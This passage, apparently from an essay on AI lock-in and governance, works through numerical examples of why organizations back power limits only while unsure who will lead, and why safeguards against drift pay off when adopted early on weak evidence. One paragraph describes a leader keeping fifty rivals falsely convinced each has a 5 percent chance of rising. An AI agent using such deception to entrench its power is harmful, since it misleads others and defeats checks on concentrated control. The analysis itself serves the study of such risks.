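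This argument is strong while organizations don't know which of them will lead, but it weakens quickly once they do. Suppose that without limits, one of fifty organizations will end up with 1,000 units and the rest with 10 each, because the leader's dominance wastes a great deal. With limits, each will have 50. An organization with a 1 in 50 chance of leading expects about 30 units without limits, so it votes for limits. Once the leader is known, it will oppose limits because they would reduce its share from 1,000 units to 50.

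The opposition starts much earlier than that, though. An organization expects more than 50 units without limits once its chance of leading exceeds about 4 percent, only twice the average. Extra resources may matter less to an organization that already has many. If it values resources by their square root, for example, it will support limits until its chance of leading reaches about 14 percent.

Organizations can also overestimate their chances of becoming the single leader. The essay suggests that a leader might keep the others convinced that they are about to rise too. It would only have to persuade each one that its own chance was 5 percent. Fifty organizations could all believe this, even though their actual chances can't add up to more than 100 percent.

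The essay describes accepting the limits as a matter of consistency, because an agent would want others to keep the same rule. Consistency may not be enough to persuade an agent that cares only about its own resources. Such an agent has a reason to sign while it might still lose, but once it has won, the same goal gives it a reason to break the rule. The others therefore have to make the rule enforceable before anyone is strong enough to ignore it, and the rule has to cover more than one kind of power. According to the essay, if they cap computing hardware, the advantage may move to better data or to influence over whoever writes the rules.

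Agents with a shared goal don't mind who leads as long as the leader pursues the goal well. They therefore don't need this argument, and would limit the leader's power mainly to guard against mistakes.

### Adopting early, on weak evidence

Safeguards usually take the least effort before drift has gone far. Suppose one office out of a thousand adopts the town template, which then spreads 5 percent faster per round than the others. It reaches ten offices after about 47 rounds, a hundred after 97 and five hundred after 142. Early on, the foundation could reverse the change by converting a few offices, but it would have almost no evidence of a problem. By the time the evidence was obvious, it would have to convert hundreds of offices, which might have enough votes to prevent it.

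Agents that wait for proof will often wait too long. If a safeguard takes 2 units of resources now and repairing the damage later would take 20, adopting it now is better whenever the chance of serious drift is above 10 percent. But when the evidence is weak, one lineage may reasonably put the chance at 5 percent and another at 15. Agents with a shared goal can pool what they know and settle on an estimate, but agents with different goals have a reason to exaggerate or play down the danger, depending on whose resources would be used.

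Goal-stable agents can make the decision easier by starting small and adding stability in stages. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that some costs, such as that of building a system to vet important AI agents, are largely fixed, so an institution that has already paid them may be able to add further stability cheaply. The foundation could begin with a yearly regional survey and a rule that automatically funds more inspections if the share of clinics in villages falls. Its members would vote on the inspections before anyone knew which offices would have to pay for them.

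According to the study, a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will eventually enter one. If the fifty organizations had a 1 percent chance each year of agreeing on a permanent safeguard, they would have a 63 percent chance of agreeing within a century. But drift can also become permanent, for instance when organizations that benefit from it gain control of the rules. If the chance of that is 3 percent each year, the safeguard will come first only about a quarter of the time.
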